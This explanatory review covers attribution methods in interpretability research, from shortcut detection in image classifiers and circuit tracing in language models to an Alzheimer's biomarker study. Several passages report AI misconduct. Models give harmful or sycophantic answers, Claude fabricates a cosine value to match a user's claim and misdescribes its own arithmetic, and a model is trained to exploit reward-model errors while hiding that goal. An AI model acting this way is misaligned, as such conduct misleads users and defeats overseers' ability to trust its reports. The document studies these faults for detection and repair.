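Hand inspection of the flags from one CLIP model yielded 232 failures:

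| Kind of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Writing visible in the image | 21 |
| Misleading visual correlation | 57 |

Two thirds of them therefore came from the wording of the labels, and only 57 were visual correlations like the source tag. Dreyer and colleagues used these cases to test how well several CLIP models separated true class members from the misleading images, as measured by AUROC. Larger models did better. Adding a phrase such as "an image of" before the class name helped with visible writing but less with double meanings. Simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image representations handled ambiguous names better because they do not use the name, but they were more prone to misleading visual correlations.

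The rule misses shortcuts that are common in the class. Suppose the source tag adds 5 to the horse score when it is present and 0 when it is absent. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, the average contribution is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so a picture with the tag has a z of (5 − 1) / 2 = 2, which is too low for the rule to flag. For any pattern that is either present or absent, z exceeds 3 only if fewer than one in ten reference images contain the pattern. Clustering is better for finding common shortcuts.

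### Red skin

Dreyer and colleagues also applied their approach to WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for images of skin lesions. They trained a simple classifier on its output to separate melanomas from other lesions. Two of the latents with the highest attributions were for a red or pink hue in the background, and they accounted on average for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output.

They changed the amount of red in the test images to test whether the hue mattered. With more red, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness had pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma", an error that would mean missed cancers in a clinic.

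They then trained a new classifier, adding random amounts of the red-hue direction to the image representations during training so that redness became a less reliable guide to the label. Reddening the images now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. The new classifier is more resistant to artificial reddening, but images from another clinic, with different cameras and lighting, would be a harder test.

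In the new classifier, one of the two latents counted in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the red belongs to the lesion itself, since some melanomas lack dark pigment and look pink or red. The latent may therefore have mixed a shortcut with a real medical sign, and removing it completely could have discarded useful information.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

A researcher who can recognise a behaviour but does not know its cause can use the contrast score of Dupre la Tour and Mossing to search for it. The researcher supplies outputs with and without the behaviour, the program ranks features by the difference in their average attribution between the two sets, and a person inspects the top-ranked features.

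Suppose that the hospital's network classifies some benign scans as malignant. The researchers compare these with benign scans that it classified correctly:

| Feature | Average attribution, wrongly "malignant" | Average attribution, correctly "benign" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion shape | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed texture | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Scanner mark | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The texture contributes most in both sets, but the scanner mark ranks first, and nobody had to suspect it beforehand. The ranking depends on which sets are compared. A researcher who wants to learn about lungs might instead compare malignant scans that only the network recognised with malignant scans that the radiologists also recognised. The texture might then rank first, but so might the mark if more of the scans the radiologists missed came from scanner A.

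When many features are compared, some will also differ by chance. If 30,000 latents had no real difference between the two sets and their sample averages were normally distributed, about 40 would still be more than three standard errors higher in the first set. The simplest precaution is to rank the features on half of the examples and check the top-ranked ones on the other half.

### Giving a feature a name

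Each of these procedures produces numbered features or groups of images, which someone has to name, usually from the top examples. For images, researchers can automate the naming by choosing the word with the highest matching score, as defined above. For text, they often give the top passages to another language model and ask it for a short description. They can check the description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

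A word list always produces a best match, even if no word on it fits. Suppose the list for the lung scans contains "nodule", "scar" and "blood vessel", and "scar" is the closest to the unnamed texture. The researchers would file the feature under "scar" and miss a pattern they might have learned from. A language model's description can fail in the same way, since it also has to use familiar words. Dreyer and colleagues add that the CLIP model they used for naming may itself have learned misleading correlations or mishandle ambiguous words.

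Names can also be true but too broad. "Red hue" fits both a latent for reddish skin around the lesion and one for a reddish lesion, which have quite different medical meanings. The top examples can mislead too, as they did with the "white strokes" units of Achtibat and colleagues. It is therefore safer to check weaker activations and the images where the feature contributed most, as well as the top examples, before trusting a name.

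### An independent trial of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds shortcuts and how well several methods then remove them. They built most of their datasets so that a confounder almost perfectly predicted the label, and trained a small image network on each. In a typical dataset of 1,000 images, only 10 images in a class broke the correlation. Accuracy on validation images with the same bias did not reveal that a network relied on the confounder. One network for detecting breast cancer in tissue images reached 99.0% on such images but 55.3% on a balanced test set.

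They clustered attributions from internal layers rather than heatmaps of pixels, and tried many settings. They accepted a result if the groups matched the known confounder well enough to be useful:

| Task | Confounder | Usable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | One of two versions |
| Blond or not | Gender | Neither version |
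| Cancer in breast tissue | Colour cast of the hospital | One version, and one class of the other |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | The only version |

Even the usable groups contained many errors. In the smile dataset, SpRAy put 30 non-smiling faces into the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 of the 10 non-smiling faces that belonged there were among them. Delzer and Bender think the task was harder than with the original horse tags, which were either present or absent, because every picture here had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The small number of exceptions probably also made it harder.

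Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers had to plot the images as points on a plane, draw boundaries around the groups by hand and repeat this for different layers and settings. The best layer depended on the confounder. It was an intermediate layer for background brightness and one of the last layers for most other confounders. The appearance of the heatmaps was not a reliable guide to the quality of the groups, since poor-looking heatmaps sometimes gave excellent groups.

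Delzer and Bender already knew which confounder they wanted to find. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the groups, because that person would not have known which of the many plots to believe. This is a serious problem for a tool whose main appeal is that users don't need to know the answer beforehand. The study covered only SpRAy, so it doesn't show whether rules based on SAE latents would have done better.

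Most repair methods in the study need labels showing which images contain the confounder. One of them penalises the network for reacting to the confounder's direction in its activations. On the follicle images, this method raised the network's average accuracy across the combinations of class and confounder from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used labels from SpRAy. A simpler method, which removes the direction from the activations and then retrains the later layers, improved the network in every case where SpRAy supplied the labels, though usually by less than the best alternative.

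Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most successful repair, works without such labels. A second model changes each image just enough to reverse the network's answer. If it makes the watermark bolder and the network now answers "smiling", a teacher sees that the mouth has not changed and labels the altered image "not smiling", and the image is added to the training data. The alterations also help with the search, because they show the teacher what the network responds to. The method gave the best average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and in one version of the smile task it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%. On one version of the tissue images it brought no improvement, and the researchers could not explain why. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data, whereas a hospital would need an expert to do this work. Bender was also the lead author of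 the paper that introduced the method, so this part of the comparison is less independent than the rest.

Some of SpRAy's failures may be useful leads for somebody who is searching without a hypothesis. On the tissue images, it sometimes grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. The pictures with the bar all came from one hospital and, in the sample, all belonged to one class. On the blond-hair images, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had not planted either pattern and had no labels for them, so they did not pursue them, and nobody knows how much the networks relied on the bar or the background.

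## What has attribution on internal features found in language models?

In image models, people can usually see the pattern once they know where to look, as with the source tag or the reddish skin. But many patterns in language models are intermediate steps between a text and the next word, and nothing in the text marks them. Researchers therefore often trace how internal features affect one another as well as the output.

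### Circuits made of latents

Marks and colleagues call the traced network a sparse feature circuit. They score all latents by attribution, keep those above a threshold, and use a similar approximation to estimate how each one affects later ones. In the resulting diagram, the nodes are latents and SAE error terms, and the links show which nodes influence which.

Attribution on internal features has shown how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. To continue "The athlete that the managers like" correctly, a model must give "does" a higher probability than "do", because the verb belongs to "athlete" even though "managers" is closer. In Pythia-70M, some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Part of their influence went directly to latents that favour the matching verb form. Another part reached the position where the model predicts the verb through latents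 that detect where the inserted clause begins and ends. Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, used the same two routes, and also had latents that tracked whether a noun phrase was singular or plural until the phrase ended.

To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, the team set every node outside the circuit to its average value. They scored the result on a scale from 0, the performance with every node averaged, to 1, the intact model's performance. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took around 1,500. These figures exclude the earliest part of the network, where latents respond to particular words that appeared in the sentences used to find the circuit but not in the test sentences.

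The circuit that the team annotated for the "athlete" sentences was smaller, with 86 nodes, and scored 0.21, so the account of clause boundaries covers about a fifth of how the model chooses the verb. Some of the nodes were also error terms, which nobody can interpret. Removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activations severely damaged its performance.

### Removing gender from a classifier

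Agreement between subject and verb is something that designers want a model to learn. Marks and colleagues also used circuits to remove a pattern that designers would not want, in a procedure they call SHIFT (short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Train a classifier on labelled data.
2. Compute the circuit behind its accuracy on those data.
3. Have a person inspect each latent in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
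4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still at zero.

Their experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The final test used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

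The circuit contained 67 latents. Many detected gendered pronouns or names, and only a few responded to nursing or academic life. One latent was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and set them to zero.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
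| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (with "professor" counted as male), so the ideal value is 50%. The last column gives the profession accuracy for the worst of the four groups. Calculating from its overall profession and gender accuracies, the original classifier correctly labeled about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, the same calculation gives 95% and 91%.

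The improvement depended on which latents the team removed. Setting 55 random latents to zero changed almost nothing. Removing 55 neurons raised accuracy to only 75.5%, even though a program had used the balanced data to choose them, because the neurons that carried gender also carried profession. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave an average score of 81.5 to the latents that mattered most for this task and 36.0 to the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find the latents harder to interpret.

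With Gemma-2-2B, the team removed 43 of 46 latents, and accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. The removal evidently also damaged some of the information about profession. Retraining then raised accuracy to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data. Before retraining, SHIFT did worse on this model than a simple alternative, which reached 90.2% by letting the classifier use only the similarity between a biography and 20 keywords chosen in advance, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

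### Was the task too easy?

Other researchers have since objected that this experiment does not show that an SAE is necessary. In these biographies, gender is mostly visible in single words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". The critics repeated the Pythia experiment but set only 10 of the 55 latents to zero, all from the SAE on the model's representation of each word before any layer had processed it. Profession accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. When they set only the other 45 latents to zero, the figures were 84% and 58.5%. Most of the benefit was therefore available from latents that do little more than recognise words.

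The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier without an SAE. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. That classifier read an earlier layer of Pythia-70M than Marks and colleagues had used. On the original layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%.

SHIFT does have an advantage over deleting pronouns, because a person who inspects the 67 latents can discover that gender is the problem without knowing it beforehand. That advantage is small on this dataset, since ranking words by how unevenly they are distributed between the two professions would have put "she" and "he" near the top. Marks and colleagues also knew about gender from the start, because they built the dataset around it. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise an unwanted signal among the latents,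 but not that they would have recognised one they did not expect.

The critics would like SHIFT tested on signals that a word list cannot remove, such as the difference between doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person, though they do not consider it a bad method. Later studies with similar methods used more complex datasets and had promising results, but the critics still considered these settings fairly artificial.

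### One behaviour, two mechanisms

SHIFT starts from a task that a person has chosen, but Marks and colleagues also let a program choose the behaviours to study. They searched a large collection of texts for places where Pythia-70M gave the correct next token a probability of at least 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment. They dropped places where the model could simply copy a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. For each remaining place, they recorded numbers describing the model's internal state, such as its activations or the estimated effects of its features, and they clustered the places by these numbers. Each cluster was a candidate behaviour, and the program computed a circuit for each one, producing thousands of circuits.

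In one cluster, the next word was always "to" before a verb. The circuit contained two mechanisms, although the task looked like a single skill. One responded to words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to". The other responded to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Both made "to" more likely in the model's last layer, but they did not fully merge.

Another cluster consisted of sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". Some latents moved any number or letter on by one. Others were much narrower and detected, for example, that a 3 had earlier followed the same word. Together they produced the next number, 4. Someone who saw only that correct output could not tell whether the model had a general rule for counting, rules for particular numbers, or both.

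These examples are good evidence that the method can correct a person's first impression of a behaviour. The quality of the other circuits is much harder to judge. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating the clusters and circuits as an open problem, and the public website presents the circuits without labels, so somebody still has to read them.

### One latent behind two faults

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to investigate faults that had already appeared in a model's answers. Their first case was a model that researchers had trained to give inaccurate health information. It also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

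OpenAI had previously studied this effect by comparing activations before and after the harmful training and selecting the latents that had changed most. That method requires two closely related models, and a latent can change a lot without causing the behaviour. The contrast score requires only one model that sometimes misbehaves. The team calculated it from 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers and kept the top 100 latents.

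Many of these latents had a plausible connection with the fault. The words closest to their directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". In the steering tests, the team suppressed each latent in the misaligned model and activated it in a separate model without the fault, and GPT-5 graded the results. They did the same with 100 latents chosen by the old criterion, the difference in activation between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that could reduce or produce the fault, and the average effect was larger.

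The team got the same result in a second case, where the model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 148 pairs of answers for this case.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not find the advantage of attribution surprising, but the comparison changed the models used as well as the method. The attribution list came from pairs of answers by one model, while the activation list came from two different models. The result favours the new procedure as a whole over the old one, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the gradient.

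The same latent ranked first in both cases, which is surprising because attacking people and agreeing with them too readily seem to have little in common. It also produced each fault more strongly than any other latent on the two lists. Adding it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call one latent "provocative". It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it activates most strongly on long, highly emotional political arguments. When they added its direction to the model's activations, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory answers.

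The 53% and 40% come from adding the latent to models without the faults, so they show only what the latent can do, not how much the original bad answers depended on it. The team also tried subtracting individual latents from the faulty models, and in many cases this reduced the faults.

The grading also leaves it uncertain whether the latent represents a harmful intention or mostly an emphatic style. Steering can push a latent well beyond its usual level, and a grader may mark inflammatory text as misaligned whatever its content. An emphatic style would also explain the connection between the two faults, since a model can be emphatic both when it insists that a user is right and when it insults somebody. Researchers could test this by checking whether the latent still contributes when the model gives harmful advice in a calm tone.

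### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace the links between features for one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which uses a more readable substitute for part of the model:

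1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each token. The transcoder does this with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. An SAE, by comparison, only rewrites the activations at one point in the model.
2. Run a prompt through this substitute. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original model, and add error terms wherever the substitute differs from it.
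3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the minor contributions.
4. Have a person name the remaining features and combine similar ones into groups.
5. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The attribution graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

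### Rhymes

A language model produces one token at a time, and the team expected it to write rhyming verse the same way, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the features that led it to write "rabbit".

Important features were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Interventions on these features had an effect only at the line break.

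Lindsey and colleagues then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It often changed the whole line to make the word fit.

"Planning" here means that features for a later word are active in advance and influence the words before it. The team found such features in about half the poems it examined, and in those poems the interventions are strong evidence of planning. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned.

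### Addition, and the model's account of it

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it calculates the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately. One group of features produces a value of about 92. Another responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and produces a last digit of 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The team then asked the model how it had done the sum. It described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but its features did not work that way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. Asking a model is therefore not a reliable way to find out which pattern it uses.

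An even clearer mismatch occurred when the team gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed that the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but gave it as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing the user's answer by 5.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on texts without any visible arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. It added the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Few people would have looked for addition in a list of references, and the team found it by reading texts on which the feature was active.

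### A hidden goal

Attribution graphs have also helped explain a model with a planted fault. Companies often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers and can have systematic errors, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude on invented documents about such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them and not to reveal this when asked.

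Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these errors and tested it on 100 short prompts. The feature was active on all of them when they were formatted as a conversation with the assistant, but on only one when they were not. The team had not expected this, because most of the prompts had nothing to do with the errors.

Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability that the model would follow its poem with an unrequested verse about that poem, from about 48% to 12%. The verse exploited an error that the model had learned about from the documents but had never been directly trained to exploit.

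In the chocolate case, most of the influence on the answer "chocolate" came from general cooking features, not the features for reward-model errors, so training had apparently also created a direct link between recipes and chocolate. Suppressing the features for reward-model errors still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The team knew about the hidden goal in advance, which made the relevant features much easier to recognise. The result shows that attribution graphs can explain how a known goal affects answers, but finding an unknown goal would be harder.

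### How often the method works

The published examples are success cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The rhyming and addition examples therefore don't show how much of an ordinary answer the method would explain.

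Some of the gaps are in the error terms. Others arise because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. As a result, the graph for the cosine problem cannot show why the model used the user's answer.

The interventions have weaknesses too. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, for example, the team had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level. Some effects on features also agree with the graph simply because of how the intervention works, so the team gives most weight to changes in the final output. Some predictions failed, including one about features for unfamiliar names. These features appeared to help the model decline questions about people it knew nothing about, but activating them in a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan was not enough to make it decline.

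These limits matter especially when a search finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed one.

The researchers also considered whether they could have guessed their results without the method. They thought not, but they call this judgment subjective because they had not recorded their expectations beforehand. The best evidence for it is probably the rhyme case, where they had expected the model to improvise. Speed is a more practical advantage. When the method works, an experienced person can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, although the tests take longer.

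### Facts about models and facts about the world

Hu and colleagues would call these results discoveries within a model. Several could help people repair the model. SHIFT removed an unwanted signal from a classifier, and subtracting certain latents made OpenAI's faulty models behave better. A pattern can be useful for such repairs whether or not people learn anything new about the world from it.

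The two mechanisms for predicting "to" were new to the researchers, but they are facts about Pythia-70M rather than about English. Grammarians already knew that both "excited to" and "asked us to" are correct, and another model might handle both with one mechanism. By contrast, a library catalogue would confirm the link between a journal's volume number and its year without any reference to Claude, but librarians already knew about that link.

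A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues has the same limitation. They described to the model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and abnormal liver values, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not contain the word, and answered "visual disturbances". When the team suppressed these features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. This is convincing evidence that the diagnosis was an intermediate step in the answer. But pre-eclampsia is a textbook diagnosis for these symptoms, and the model presumably learned it from text people wrote.

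A language model can in principle combine such texts into a conclusion that nobody has drawn, but none of these studies looked for one. New facts seem more likely to come from models trained directly on measurements, such as DNA sequences or medical scans, which can contain patterns that nobody has described.

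## Did attribution find a new blood marker for Alzheimer's disease?

In January 2026 Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, announced the results of a study with Prima Mente, which uses AI to study brain diseases. They had examined Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA in a blood sample. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), the model relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments, which the researchers had not expected. A simple classifier based on fragment lengths then had some success at detecting the disease in a second group of people. If the finding holds up, attribution has led researchers to a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease, that they would otherwise have overlooked.

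### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the bloodstream in short pieces called cell-free DNA. In healthy people, most of it comes from white blood cells. Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* that damaged tissues add their own DNA, so a blood sample may contain DNA from dying brain cells. Cell-free DNA typically has a half-life of only 15 to 30 minutes, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in the review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*. A sample therefore reflects cells that died recently.

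The mix of fragment lengths depends on how cells pack their DNA and how they die. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around each spool, and about 20 more link it to the next. Enzymes cut the exposed DNA more easily than the wrapped DNA, so the most common fragment has about 167 base pairs. The study of such patterns is called "fragmentomics".

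Cell-free DNA also carries methylation. Cells attach small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to some of the C's in their DNA. This helps control which genes are active. The pattern differs between cell types, so it can help show which type of cell a fragment came from. Suppose a stretch of DNA is methylated in 90% of neurons and 10% of other cells. If 14% of the fragments from that stretch are methylated, then about 5% of all the fragments from that stretch came from neurons.

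### How Pleiades classifies a blood sample

Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in a preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*. The model's largest version has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either one letter of the sequence or a mark for a methyl group. The model first learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct DNA, and neither task involves a diagnosis.

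To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a second network:

1. Keep only the fragments from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.
2. Let Pleiades turn each fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers from the model's last layer.
3. Combine the embeddings from each region into one, then combine the regions into a single embedding for the person.
4. Calculate from this embedding whether the person has Alzheimer's disease.

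The training data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, but the second network had only 81 labels to learn from, one per person, so it could have relied on differences between the patients' and controls' blood that were unrelated to the disease.

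### Nine latents

Goodfire's team first trained probes on the embeddings of single fragments. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at identifying the region of the genome it came from. These results showed what information the embeddings contained, but not whether the classifier used it.

The team then trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution to its latents. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's disease and cell-free DNA had focused on it.

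The attribution scores of the SAE's latents may understate the contribution of methylation. Length is easy for a model like Pleiades to represent, because a model that predicts a fragment token by token benefits from tracking its position, whatever the person's health. Every fragment also has a length, while a methylation pattern related to disease may occur on only a few. An SAE would probably describe length well but could leave a rare methylation pattern in its error term, which the latents' scores don't include.

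The latents that correlate with length may also carry some information about methylation. Liu and colleagues report that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. And because Pleiades reads methyl groups as tokens, a methylated fragment is a slightly longer sequence for the model than an unmethylated fragment with the same number of base pairs.

The team also reduced the embeddings to three dimensions and found that the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. They measured how sharply the curve bends at each point, and some of the lengths that stood out were biologically meaningful, including 167 base pairs. Goodfire inconsistently describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in the results and a peak in the discussion. Since 167 is the most common length in cell-free DNA, a model trained on such DNA might represent it in a special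 way even if that length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's disease.

### A classifier that people can read

The team next tested whether fragment lengths could detect the disease without Pleiades. This was sensible because it replaced the latents, whose meaning is uncertain, with lengths that can be measured directly. For each of 354 regions associated with four types of neural and immune cells, they calculated seven numbers per person, such as the average length and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person.

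They replaced each measurement with its rank among that person's measurements, to reduce differences between batches of samples. Suppose the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and stay the same if a laboratory's procedure adds 6 base pairs to all three averages. But if it adds 6 base pairs only to the first, that average rises to 166 and its rank changes from 1 to 2. Ranking therefore removes only distortions that affect all regions alike.

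To choose among the candidates, the team drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, with some people appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all. They kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 of these samples. This excluded measurements that were useful only because of a few unusual people. But every sample came from the same 81 people, so a measurement that separated the whole group by coincidence could still pass.

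The final classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. The share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core appeared especially often among the 11 measurements. Goodfire takes this as support for the idea that faulty gene regulation in Alzheimer's leads to truncated fragments.

Some of the selected regions were close to known risk genes for Alzheimer's disease or to other genes plausibly linked to it. This is weak support, because the team had started with regions from brain and immune cells, where such genes are likely to turn up anyway. Goodfire writes that somebody still has to confirm whether these regions regulate the genes.

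The team tested the classifier on 25 people from another cohort, called OPTIMA. They also built classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, using the same selection procedure:

| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
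| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### How much 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, which is some evidence that the classifier does better than guessing. But the interval is so wide that the test could be anything from nearly useless to excellent. An AUROC is the share of patient–control pairs in which the patient gets the higher score. If the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 controls, there would be 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC to about 0.70.

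The claim that length works better than methylation is less certain still. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, slightly above the estimate of 0.78 for length. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two classifiers are equally good, particularly when both were tested on the same people, so the team would need an interval for the difference between the two AUROCs. Adding methylation to length raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, but 25 people are far too few to establish an increase that small.

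The comparison also depends on how the team summarised methylation. They used statistics such as its average and spread in each region, and a different summary might have worked better. But other researchers have also found the methylation signal hard to detect. Macías and colleagues compared cell-free DNA from 33 patients and 30 controls, and found no single methylation site that differed significantly after correcting for the number of sites. They did confirm a difference in one region with a second method, and average methylation at one site there was 31% in patients and 19% in controls.

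Goodfire acknowledges that the data are "a small sample from a limited demographic and geographic context" and that the intervals are wide.

### The Parkinson's test

On data from Parkinson's disease, the final classifier had an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire interprets this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease and could help doctors tell the two diseases apart.

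The result makes it less likely that the classifier detects neurodegeneration in general. But a classifier that had learned a peculiarity of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would also score about 0.5 on another dataset without it. Testing the classifier on blood from people with several kinds of dementia, collected at the same clinics in the same way, would give a clearer answer.

Other illnesses could matter too. In *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients*, Curtis, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed cell-free DNA from 882 people. They had wanted to find hidden cancers in patients with blood clots, but noticed that many of these patients had the fragment patterns of cancer without having cancer. Patients with some autoimmune diseases had similar patterns. The patterns correlated strongly with markers of inflammation in the blood, and Curtis and colleagues think inflammation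 is the most likely cause.

If the people with Alzheimer's disease in the two cohorts also had more inflammation or clotting disorders than the controls, fragment lengths could separate the groups for reasons that aren't specific to Alzheimer's. Matching patients and controls by age and sex does not rule this out. Macías and colleagues excluded people with other conditions that might have raised their cell-free DNA levels, which is a useful precaution in such studies.

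### What happens to the blood

Fragment lengths also depend on what happens to a sample before sequencing. Liu and colleagues describe several causes:

- **Waiting time.** In a common type of tube, which contains the anticoagulant EDTA, white blood cells release DNA if the laboratory takes too long to separate the plasma. Stabilising tubes reduce this.
- **Storage.** Temperature, transport, and freezing and thawing can affect the stability of the DNA, although the evidence on repeated freezing is mixed.
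- **Preparation.** Common sequencing methods favour fragments of 100 to 500 base pairs, and different preparation methods capture different kinds of DNA.
- **Meals.** In healthy people, the share of short fragments rose 30 minutes after a meal and the share of long ones fell. Two hours after the meal, the trend had reversed.

Any of these could differ between patients and controls. Patients might give blood in the morning at a memory clinic, and healthy volunteers after lunch at a research centre. Or the patients' samples might come from an old freezer collection, while the controls' blood is fresh. The model would then find a real difference in fragment length that had nothing to do with the brain.

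Macías and colleagues found a related problem in their own data. About half of their samples contained DNA that was longer than expected for cell-free DNA. On average, this long DNA made up 55% of the DNA in patients' samples and 42% in controls'. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but samples with more long DNA also had higher methylation readings, so the researchers adjusted all their later analyses for it. Standard sequencing would miss much of this very long DNA, so the same contamination might affect Pleiades less. It still shows that samples from patients and controls can differ in quality even in a careful study.

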